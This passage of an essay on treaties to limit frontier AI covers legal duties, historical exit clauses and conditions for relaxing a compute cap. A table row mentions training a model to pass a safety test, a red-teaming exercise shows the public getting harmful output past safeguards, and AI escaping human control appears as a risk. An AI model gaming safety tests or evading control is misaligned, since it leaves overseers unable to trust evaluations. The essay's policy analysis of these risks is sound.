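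A duty to regulate AI also does not imply a duty to limit it. A government could say that it had done enough by requiring safety tests, and the argument does not oblige it to join a treaty. It could also raise a legal version of the self-defeat objection by replying that AI will produce life-saving medicines, so the right to life is a reason against limiting AI too.

No court could easily enforce such a duty. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, but that opinion took more than two years and is not binding. A favourable opinion would help governments that want negotiations to argue for them, but they would still have to negotiate the limits and inspections.

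### How earlier treaties end

Any agreement to limit AI needs a way to loosen the limit. In the earlier example, the revocable treaty was worth more than the permanent one only because its parties could lift it when AI proved safe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once states have achieved its goal. Their exit terms mostly cover expiry on a set date or early withdrawal by a state.

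The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the first possible date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used that clause to leave in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some states still regard that withdrawal as invalid.

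Arms negotiators had little reason to set conditions for lifting limits on nuclear warheads, because nobody expected research to make the warheads harmless. But many supporters of an AI limit want it so that researchers have time to make superintelligence safe. The draft by Scher and colleagues still follows the arms treaties in having unlimited duration and no conditions in its articles for lifting the ban. In their discussion of the draft, they suggest some conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

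Under the draft, a country that thought those conditions had been met would have to persuade both the United States and China, because amendments need only their agreement. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

### What could loosen a limit

Finke compares conditions for relaxing an agreement that, like the draft ban, caps the computing power used in training. A good condition should track the real danger, be easy to check, leave states enough freedom that they don't break the agreement, and preferably have worked before. The table shows Finke's ratings for the first two qualities and how a government or company could exploit each condition.

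| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | How someone could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed expiry date | Low | High | Prepare a huge training run for the day after |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Stage an incident to keep the cap, or hide one to lift it |
| Progress in safety, judged by experts or tests | High | Medium | Appoint friendly experts, or train a model to pass the test |
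| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Refuse to join, so that the cap stays |
| Extraordinary events, as grounds for leaving | Low | Low | Call an ordinary setback an emergency |

Expiry dates are valuable because they force governments to look at the evidence again. Kenya's government faced no such requirement with its ban on genetically modified food. But an expiry date can arrive before researchers have solved the problem, and Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough. A cap set at a fixed number of computing operations also allows more capable AI as algorithms improve, whether or not the danger has fallen.

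A period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose AI is either safe or has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident each year. Unsafe AI would still have a 59% chance of going five years without one. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that AI was unsafe should still put that chance at about 13% after those five years. The parties also need to know whether the models the treaty forbids are safe, and those years would only test the models it allows.

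Expert panels can consider the danger directly, but much depends on what states ask them. A panel asked for the probability of extinction would probably split as experts do now, and each government would want to appoint people who shared its view. Finke suggests that states could instead ask the panel to judge solutions to specific technical problems, as mathematicians judge solutions to famous open problems. Those questions would be easier to settle, but even if every problem on the list were solved, the list might have left out a problem that mattered.

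Tests can mislead in the same way. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. If the parties had raised a cap because of the first result, they would have acted too early.

Finke recommends combining several of these conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

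This is more practical than asking negotiators to define "safe" at the outset, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who wants the agreement to fail. Finke assumes that 33 parties sign: China and the members of NATO. If all of them must approve the extension, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, there is a 49% chance that at least one refuses and the limits lapse. If only the United States and China must approve it, the chance falls to about 4%. Finke mentions letting a smaller group decide as a possible variation.

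The draft ban has the opposite default: its limits stay until both leading powers agree to loosen them. A government that expected to lose a renewed race could therefore keep the limits in place long after the danger had passed. The better default depends on which mistake is worse. Under the revocable treaty's payoffs, keeping the limits on a safe technology means a loss of 30, and lifting them from an uncontrollable one means a loss of 1,060. On those figures, the limits should stay by default unless the chance that AI is uncontrollable has fallen below about 2.8%.

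Withdrawal clauses raise a similar problem. Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. But a member that simply wanted to race could use the same clause, and the others would have only four months to react. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing state would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, the remaining parties could attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. Few governments would leave on those terms, and many would refuse to join because of them.
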